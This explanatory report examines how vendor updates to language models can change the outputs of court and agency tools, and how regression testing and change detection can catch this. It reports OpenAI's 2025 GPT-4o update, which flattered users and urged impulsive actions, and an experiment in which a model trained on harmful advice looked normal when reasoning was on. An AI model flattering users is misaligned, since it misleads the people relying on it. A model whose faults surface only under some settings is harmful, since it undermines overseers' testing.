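# Change control and regression testing when vendors update models used by courts and agencies

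## What changes when a vendor updates a model used by a court or agency?

Courts and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find law, summarise files, draft documents, translate, sort incoming cases, check whether people qualify for benefits and estimate risks such as reoffending. Many of the newer tools run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Most public bodies rent these models from vendors, the companies that supply a model or a tool built on one, instead of training their own. Vendors revise, replace and withdraw models on their own schedule, so an update can change how a tool applies a statute even when neither legislation nor case law has changed.

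The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) has listed 176 digital tools for courts, mostly European, including 51 added in 2025. It found that courts increasingly deployed language models for research and drafting that year, whereas earlier entries were mostly general digitisation. In the United States, federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, more than double the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. That count includes many uses that decide nobody's rights, such as Department of Labor software that spots odd values in price surveys. The department also lists a tool, not yet deployed, that would summarise documents from investigations of employee benefit plans.

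Some uses are much closer to a decision. The US Social Security Administration plans to improve how it decides disability claims by upgrading systems including a tool that analyses the language of medical records (Technology Modernization Fund, *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*). In Britain, a tribunal judge disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents for a ruling, though not for legal research (Legal Futures, *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*). He said he had checked the summaries and treated them as a first draft.

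In this invented example, a benefits agency pays an allowance to anyone who "cannot prepare a simple meal without help". In September 2024, the country's highest court ruled that help includes being talked through the steps. Caseworkers use a claims assistant that summarises each file and proposes whether to award or refuse the allowance. One claimant's file contains two medical reports and a letter from her daughter, who talks her through each step in the kitchen every evening. Under the ruling, the assistant should propose an award.

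### The layers of a deployed system

The deployed system, which caseworkers call "the assistant," is made up of multiple parts, and several parties control pieces of it.

| Layer | What it does in the claims assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed after training, that turn a file into a summary and a proposal | Model vendor |
| Model name | Tells the vendor's servers which weights to run | Tool builder picks the name; the model vendor decides what an alias points to |
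| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Cloud vendor, within any list the customer sets |
| System instructions | Standing text that goes in with every file, such as "quote the rule before applying it" | Tool builder |
| Document search | Finds regulations, rulings and pages of the file and adds them to the request | Agency for the documents, tool builder for the search software |
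| Filters | Block requests or answers that look unsafe | Mostly the model or cloud vendor |
| Sampling settings | Govern how much chance enters the choice of each next word | Tool builder, where the model vendor allows it |

The tool builder may be a legal software company or the agency's own IT staff. Either way, the agency seldom controls the model's weights unless it hosts the model itself. A customer that hosts the model keeps full control and, as Microsoft notes, never has to update it.

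A model version is one fixed set of weights, which a vendor usually sells under a dated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a general name that the vendor can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated version, so a tool that uses the alias could run on different weights next month. However, a name without a date can also refer to a fixed version. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has sold fixed versions under undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6. The model behind OpenAI's chat-latest does change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new model under that name on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time with advice to use other models for production work.

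When a customer uses a router, the name it calls does not determine which model answers. Microsoft's model router is a language model that reads each request and picks one of more than twenty other models to answer it. In the default mode, it picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within roughly 1 to 2 percent of the best for that request. Two claimants' files can therefore go to different models on the same morning. Microsoft also adds models to the router's current version without changing the version's name, while older versions stay frozen. One refresh added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models. According to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), customers on the default configuration received the change without redeploying anything, but customers who had listed the models they accept did not receive it.

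A model's answers can change even when its weights and name stay the same. Anthropic says that it may change the request router, safety filters and sampling logic around a fixed model, and that this occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior". Changes to the tool built around a model can have larger effects. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug had discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. A new line in the system instructions had capped final replies at 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from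 the new instructions, but a broader set of tests, which Anthropic ran while removing lines one by one, showed a 3 percent drop on one test.

A fault can also lie in how documents reach the model. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An agency that fed scanned medical forms to either model could have got different readings before and after the fix, even though the model's name had not changed.

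Updating one tool can also degrade another that relies on its results. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, describes a hospital where one system's risk score sets another system's alarm thresholds. If the first vendor improves its score by recalibrating it, the second system may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because the new scores differ from those it was validated on. A triage score that feeds a claims assistant would create the same dependence.

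### Four kinds of change

Updates differ in who knows about them and who can refuse them. A **silent update** is a change to a served model or its settings that the vendor does not announce to the customer. The agency cannot refuse it because nobody there knows about it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) points out that by November 2023 OpenAI had twice updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo in ways that developers using the name could not see. In the claims assistant, a silent update might be a length limit like the one in Claude Code. Summaries become shorter, the one in this case omits the daughter's letter, and the proposal changes from award to refusal, even though the rule, the ruling and the file have not changed.

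An **announced new version** gives the customer notice and sometimes a choice. Microsoft, for example, lets customers stay on a particular version or update automatically. A customer who has pinned the tool (configured it to call one named version until someone deliberately changes it) can decline the new version for as long as the vendor still serves the old one. A customer who uses an alias or automatic updates gets the new version whether or not anyone has read the announcement. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, it also changed how its interface handles the field for top-level instructions and published a migration guide. An agency that keeps its definition of "help" in such a field would need to check that the definition still has the same effect. The new version might write better medical summaries than the old one and still propose a refusal in this case because the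 daughter never touches the pan.

**Retirement** is the date after which a vendor no longer serves a model version, and deprecation is the notice that this date is coming. The customer can choose only when to move. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Instructions carefully written for the old model can work less well on its replacement. Ma and colleagues tested OpenAI models on labelling online comments as toxic or not. With a detailed definition of toxicity in the instructions, text-davinci-003 labelled 93.8 percent of one set of comments correctly. OpenAI had scheduled that model for retirement in January 2024, and on its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the same instructions scored 73.3 percent. On the new model, short instructions with two worked examples did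 best, at 82.0 percent. The claims agency could have the same problem with its paragraph explaining what counts as help, which it wrote and tested on the old model.

In a **vendor swap**, one company's model replaces another's inside the same tool. The customer may order the swap, or the company that sells the tool may make it, in which case what the customer knows depends on what that company discloses. A political decision can also force a swap. After President Trump directed federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the chatbot's data then ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. StateChat is a general staff assistant and does not decide claims. But if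 the benefits agency made the same swap, its assistant would no longer have the September 2024 ruling on spoken help unless the document search found the ruling and added it to the request.

### Change control and regression testing

Software engineers have long used change control to manage changes like these. The organisation receives notice of a change, tests it, approves or refuses it, records the decision and, if necessary, reverses the change. Regression testing provides evidence for the decision. Staff run a fixed set of cases, called the regression suite, on the old and new versions and look for anything that got worse.

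Suppose the agency also has a conventional program that calculates payments. A programmer edits it for the new tax year and runs 500 old claims through both versions. One claim that should still come to 412 a month now comes to 398, which is enough to prove that something is wrong. The programmer can go back to the old version while reading the edited lines to find the mistake. This works only if the same claim always gives the same sum, staff can see the code, and the old program is still available.

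Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, contrast hosted language models with ordinary software components, where developers version, test and explicitly adopt each change. The vendor of a hosted model can alter its weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address customers use. A customer who notices different answers cannot tell which of these changed, or whether any did, because the same request can give different answers on different runs. In the researchers' own trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They take this to suggest a silent change to the vendor's infrastructure, but they worked by hand through a web page, with three to five runs per prompt, and chance could explain the result equally well.

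Engineers can sometimes reduce the variation by lowering a sampling setting called temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely next word more often. Ma and colleagues note that some variation remains. Some vendors have also removed the setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature.

The rule that one failed case means a bug also doesn't hold. Ma and colleagues compared five OpenAI models in pairs, treating each pair as a possible update, and found that 10.9 percent of individual answers went from right to wrong. Updates that raised overall accuracy still made at least one previously correct answer wrong 87.9 percent of the time. A court that refused every update with a new error would refuse nearly all of them, including those that help most litigants. Looking only at average accuracy would be no better, because the new errors were concentrated in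 certain kinds of cases. In one dataset, 90 percent of them occurred in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5 percent of the cases. The errors also weren't limited to close calls. In 63.8 percent of the regressions, the model had given the same answer in all twenty repeated runs. The models are old and the task was unrelated to law, so the rates are of little use for predicting how a legal tool would behave today, but the reasons for testing groups of similar cases apply equally to such a tool.

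Ma and colleagues therefore propose that a test should fail when accuracy on such a group drops past a set threshold, and that developers should record the version of the instructions alongside the version of the model. Chishti and colleagues add a gate, in which the customer writes down in advance what the tool must do, measures each category of risk separately, and holds back an update that falls short. They concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many repeat runs are enough. The gate also works only when an update needs the customer's approval. If the vendor updates the model silently, the customer can only test it afterwards.

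Vendors themselves find this hard. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic had full access to its own code, yet it needed more than a week to discover the bug and confirm the cause. Customers are largely responsible for checking announced changes. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, writes that Microsoft expects customers to evaluate, migrate and validate their applications before a model's retirement date. The agency using the claims assistant therefore needs people who know that spoken help counts, and a test case that checks it.

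## How can a court or agency tell that a model has changed?

An agency should save the vendor's release notes, its retirement notices and the model name returned with each answer. These are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only two published a list showing which dated version each alias currently runs. Of the seven that also offer a comparable chatbot, none disclosed the exact version behind it. Agencies also have to take the returned model name on trust, because no outsider can check that the weights, instructions and filters behind it are the ones the vendor evaluated. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the content, so any alteration produces a different code. Customers of the other companies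 mostly have to infer changes from how a model behaves.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study and what followed

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention in July 2023. The researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4 also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked it to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

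In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the way many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. They argued that this confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither version could really tell primes from composites. The study had also counted code as a failure if GPT-4 put explanatory text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

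Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, and the drop remained. However, they drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognize as composite, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a prime factor below 30. The easy numbers may account for much of the March version's 84 percent.

This dispute matters less to an agency than to a scientist. If a claims assistant stops quoting the rule before applying it, caseworkers get worse summaries, even if the model could still quote it when asked differently. That July, OpenAI employees conceded that an update could make GPT-4 worse at some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But the study compared two versions that OpenAI offered side by side under different names, so it could not show that a model had changed while its name stayed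 the same.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether GPT-4.1 had changed while its dated name stayed the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model decided 5,400 times how much to invest in a start-up. The same prompts were used in both years, and they varied only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini measured nine effects of these details, and together they differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, a preference for French over white American names disappeared, although no single effect passed the strictest correction for testing nine at once. A rerun five weeks after the second test showed no detectable change. The evidence is decent but not conclusive, partly because Facchini's software did not save the returned model name in 2025. The answers alone also cannot show whether OpenAI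 changed the weights or the way it served them.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses at which one company serves one model) from 10 vendors every hour for more than four months.

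Each hour, their program sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and stored the log probabilities. These numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process each request together with other customers' requests and on different chips. The program therefore compared averages. It took two neighbouring windows of 24 responses each and calculated

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

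where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later windows. If a token was missing from one response's list, the program gave it the lowest value on that list.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first window and −1.7, −0.6 and −4.2 in the second. The absolute differences are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2, so S, their average, is 1.1. The program flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 comparisons. The first condition filters out small shifts, since an S of 1.0 corresponds to tokens becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely on average. The second prevents false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy. If S had been averaging 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second threshold would be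 0.7, and the program would flag the example.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints run by seven vendors, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This does not contradict Facchini, who measured subtler differences and ran the second test about nine months after the monitoring ended.

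In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some vendors about changes they had detected by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain inferences. At least one was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

### Comparing answers instead of probabilities

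Most endpoints return no probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues obtained probabilities from 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models. A customer who sees only text can use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a model has changed. An agency would collect ten answers to each of 25 prompts when it approves a model, and the same number later. A program compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which their tokens match. If the model is unchanged, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. To judge whether a gap between these two levels of similarity could be due to chance, the program pools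 all the answers and splits them at random many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the test reports a change.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. Customers can base the prompts on their own work, so an agency could use invented claim files.

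The test is much weaker when only some requests go to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. The paper also found that changing the serving software could produce false results.

The oldest and simplest approach is to repeat a fixed benchmark. As with a regression suite, staff rerun questions with known answers, several times each, and compare the share of correct answers per question. They need no special access and can see which questions the model now answers less accurately. But the benchmark misses any change its questions do not test, and frequent runs are expensive. One project, DailyBench, ran five models through a benchmark four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

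Any comparison of answers also needs a noise floor, the rate at which an unchanged version's answers differ between runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a null test for this, which compares two independent samples from the same model. Kaplan notes that in the later journal version of the ChatGPT study, answers from the same version differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. An agency that sees 5 percent of its answers change cannot interpret that figure until it has run a null test.

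Chauvin and colleagues compared the three methods on five small open models. They made 58 altered copies of each model by training it further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Access needed | Accuracy score | Yearly cost of hourly checks | Main blind spot |
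|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 | Changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Two-sample test | Text of answers | 0.670 | $146 | Changes that affect only some requests |
| Fixed benchmark (100 algebra questions) | Text of answers | 0.878 | $332 | Anything outside its questions |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The study does not establish that probability tracking is more accurate overall than the benchmark, because their uncertainty ranges overlap. But tracking is far cheaper and more sensitive to small changes. It could reliably detect a change when about a thousandth of a model's weights were removed, while the benchmark could do so only when about a sixteenth were removed, and the two-sample test only when half were.

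### When the vendor or the tool hides more

A customer who receives only text from a vendor can still test for changes with prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model will usually make it favor one of them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The customer then samples five of these prompts 50 times each for reference, and three times each at every later check. If a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, with an accuracy score of 0.9.

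The researchers found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The monitored endpoints were mostly cheap, so the rate of change may be lower for the models that courts buy. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. It is also poorly suited to models without an adjustable temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra.

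Staff often have access only to a finished tool, not to the model directly. They can still run a fixed set of cases through the same screen that caseworkers use, at regular intervals, and save each answer with its date and any version name the tool displays. Running the set twice on the first day shows how much the answers vary by chance. This approach cannot show which layer of the tool changed, but it covers all of them. Anthropic found that the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code had not affected direct access to its models, so a customer who tested only the model would have missed them.

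The test must also use the same settings the tool uses in everyday work. Kaplan trained an open model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An agency that tests with reasoning on while its tool runs with reasoning off could miss a serious change.

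Before testing a model, the agency should read the vendor's terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied either restrict benchmarking outright or prohibit competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it. A procurement contract can secure both permission to test and advance notice of changes.

### Two incidents in the vendors' own words

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it did not proactively announce because it expected the effects to be subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One likely contributor was a new training signal that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed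 to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

If a caseworker had told such an assistant that a claimant was probably exaggerating, it might well have agreed. An agency that ran its checks monthly could have missed the whole episode, but any decisions made during it would still stand.

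Anthropic had a longer and patchier problem that summer. From August 5, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one caseworker could have repeatedly received worse answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Two more bugs began in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, the company announced on its status page that it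 had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

This would have been hard to catch from outside. If an agency had sent 100 test questions in early August, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of reaching a wrong server, there would have been a 45 percent chance that none of them did.

### From a detected change to a legal outcome

New chips can shift the probabilities a model gives for the next word after "x" as easily as retrained weights can. Probability tracking can detect a single step of further training on one conversation, which might not alter any benefit decision. It can also miss a change that matters to a claimant. The length limit that dropped the daughter's letter from the claims assistant's summary could have left the summary's first word unchanged. After an alarm, the agency knows roughly when something changed, but staff have to rerun cases whose correct outcome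 they already know to find out whether any claimant would now get a different decision.

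## Do legal answers change from one model version to the next?

Legal answers do change between model versions, sometimes for a whole class of cases at once. In one experiment, a newer OpenAI model got every case under one state's law wrong, although an older model had got them all right. Answers can also change within the same version, because a model may decide the same file differently on a second run or because someone has reworded the instructions. If an agency compares one answer from each version, and staff have edited the instructions in between, it cannot tell whether a difference comes from the new version, the new instructions or variation between runs.

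### The same version, run twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started with 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to condense each case into five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for both sides. Then they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical wording and the temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent.

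These figures overstate how often a single rerun would change the result, because one different answer in 20 was enough to make a question count as unstable. If a model names the same party in 14 of 20 runs, two new runs will disagree about 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), compared with less than 10 percent if it names the same party in 19 of 20. Many of the questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable had nearly unanimous answers. The cases were also chosen to be hard. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that picking the winner of a whole case means weighing every issue in it, so the results may not carry over to a narrow question about what a word in a statute means.

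The models are now old, but two of the findings still matter for test design. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently, so a supervisor checking for legal errors would have approved both answers. The unstable questions also differed between models, with only 24 of the 500 unstable for all three. A list of the old model's unstable questions is therefore little help in predicting which ones will be unstable for its replacement.

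In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a war-crimes appeal 100 times, each time with a seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable. When they later repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, although the overall pattern did not change significantly. An agency that had upgraded its model between the two rounds could easily have attributed all 24 changes to the new version.

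### The same version, reworded

The appeal came from an experiment by other researchers on 31 US federal judges, which varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The judges responded to sympathy and gave little weight to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while 40 percent of the judges upheld it.

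Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions. Telling it to consider sympathy did not make sympathy matter, but it removed the effect of precedent. When they asked the model to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar would, precedent mattered more than before and sympathy began to matter too. Telling it to reason as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to policy and morality as well as to rules, changed the explanation but not the outcome. The researchers concede that some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, an agency could not have predicted the effects by reading the instructions.

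*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's follow-up study (2026), summarises similar evidence from the law professor Jonathan Choi, whose experiments found that language models are highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and often disagree with one another. But sensitivity varies by model and by task. In the study's own tests, GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer every time, even after the researchers told it that it was in an experiment and listed the facts they had varied.

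The same instruction can also affect two model versions differently. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate a defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases. They ran 720 trials for each model under each of four sets of instructions. Both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, although the evidence was the same. Telling the models to reason carefully reduced this effect by 0.32 points in GPT-4o and made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. Telling them to be ready to justify the rating made no reliable difference in GPT-4o and increased the effect by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2.

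### The same case, given to successive versions

*Silicon Formalism* provides the clearest evidence of what an upgrade can do. In its test case, a woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and a court sets her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019, but the case file treats it as good law, and the researchers checked that the model did too.

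If the woman sues in Wyoming, a fixed rule requires the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If she sues in South Dakota, a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends lived. The researchers also varied which friend seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case in all. They ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, then did the same with other models. An earlier study had given the same case to 61 federal judges.

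| Who decided | Followed the law, all cases | Wyoming rule | South Dakota standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | about 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only 13 of the judges had a Wyoming case, so their 77 percent is a rough figure.

A legal answer can change from one model version to the next even when the law and the case file stay the same. In one example, a woman from Nebraska is hurt in Kansas and sues in Wyoming. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the Wyoming rule every time, which would give her $250,000. GPT-4.1, released about a year later, never applied that rule, so she would get $750,000. After a further upgrade to GPT-5, she would get $250,000 again.

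A customer who tested only South Dakota cases would have seen GPT-4.1 as an improvement. GPT-4o's 21 wrong decisions all came from South Dakota cases in which the friends had lived in Kansas, and in 12 of them the model relied on where they lived at the time of the trial rather than the accident. GPT-4.1 got all of these cases right. But Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4.1 may have favoured the law of the shared home state regardless of the governing doctrine. That would explain both its perfect score in South Dakota and its zero in Wyoming.

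The 50 percent average does not show this. Meta's Llama 4 Scout also scored 50 percent, but it was no more accurate under one state's doctrine than the other's, and it tended to avoid the damages cap. The two models' errors would therefore have hurt different litigants.

Bessis and colleagues' ratings show that an upgrade can also make a model's judgments harsher or more lenient, depending on how an agency presents the evidence and asks for ratings. When the model gave a single rating and the exonerating evidence came last, the average guilt rating rose from 3.54 with GPT-4o to 4.79 with GPT-5.2. When the model also had to give an interim rating halfway through and the incriminating evidence came last, the average fell from 6.04 to 5.35.

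Some weaknesses persist from one version to the next. According to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations all scored above 70 percent on cases under the current version of a statute and below 25 percent on cases under a superseded one. The gap remained in the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 40.6 percent of the old-law cases right at its low reasoning setting but 32.9 percent at its highest. Benefits agencies handle such cases whenever a claim covers months before a change in the law, so a new version could improve on current claims and still get backdated ones wrong.

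### How a better score can hide changed decisions

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes through both versions of a model. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920. The gain of 20 is the number of cases the new version fixed minus the number it broke. It may have fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed all 100 of the old errors and broken 80 cases that used to come out right. Engineers call a case whose outcome differs between versions a flip, and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The same gain in accuracy could therefore involve anywhere from 20 to 180 flips, including up to 80 negative ones.

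In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the real court's decision at nearly the same rate (53.9 and 52.9 percent), but they agreed with each other in only 79.3 percent of comparisons. An agency that had swapped one for the other would have seen roughly a fifth of its answers change, partly because of run-to-run variation, while its accuracy would have stayed almost the same.

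A vendor swap can have a much larger effect when the question leaves room for judgment. John Rizner and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems whether a client should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could be fully compensated. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that across 158,388 answers, every model correctly worked out the price above which breaking the contract would be profitable. But with no instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0.

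Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software and published the working paper. Advice about a profitable breach is also very different from a ruling on a benefit claim. The result is still a useful warning against relying on arithmetic tests, because all the models would have passed one and still given clients opposite advice.

### What counts as the right answer

All these accuracy figures depend on a benchmark, and the obvious one, agreement with human judges, is disputed. In the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, the judges had disagreed with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases with those of 123 retired judges, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Less variation is an advantage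 if the typical sentence is sound, but a model that is consistently too harsh would also show little variation.

Posner and Saran tried instead to measure whether a decision follows the law, but came to doubt that measure too. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. If following precedent more closely makes a better judge, then students are better judges than professionals, which Posner and Saran find hard to accept. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. On this view, judges sometimes rightly depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd result. Others reply that a judge's job is to apply the rule the legislature made.

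In the car-accident case, this dispute affects the South Dakota half of the experiment much more than the Wyoming half. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard allows a judge to choose the law of the place of the accident, so some of the "errors" there may be legitimate judgment. Wyoming's rule gives judges much less discretion. Two of the judges avoided it by invoking a public policy exception, but GPT-4.1 ignored it every time, which is a regression on almost any view of judging.

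An agency can therefore score a model against a rule that binds its staff without deciding what makes a good judge. Where the law leaves room for discretion, the agency has to decide which outcomes it accepts before it tests the new version. Otherwise it ends up using the old model's answers as the standard.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of these results come from laboratory tasks using condensed, simplified or invented cases or, in the war-crimes study, a lightly altered real one. None of the experiments tested a tool that a court or agency had deployed, and none covered asylum or benefits decisions. The newest model in the experiments on deciding cases is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family used in the test on superseded statutes. The experiments show that an upgrade can reverse outcomes for a whole class of cases,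 but a benefits agency cannot use them to estimate how often that will happen to its own claimants.

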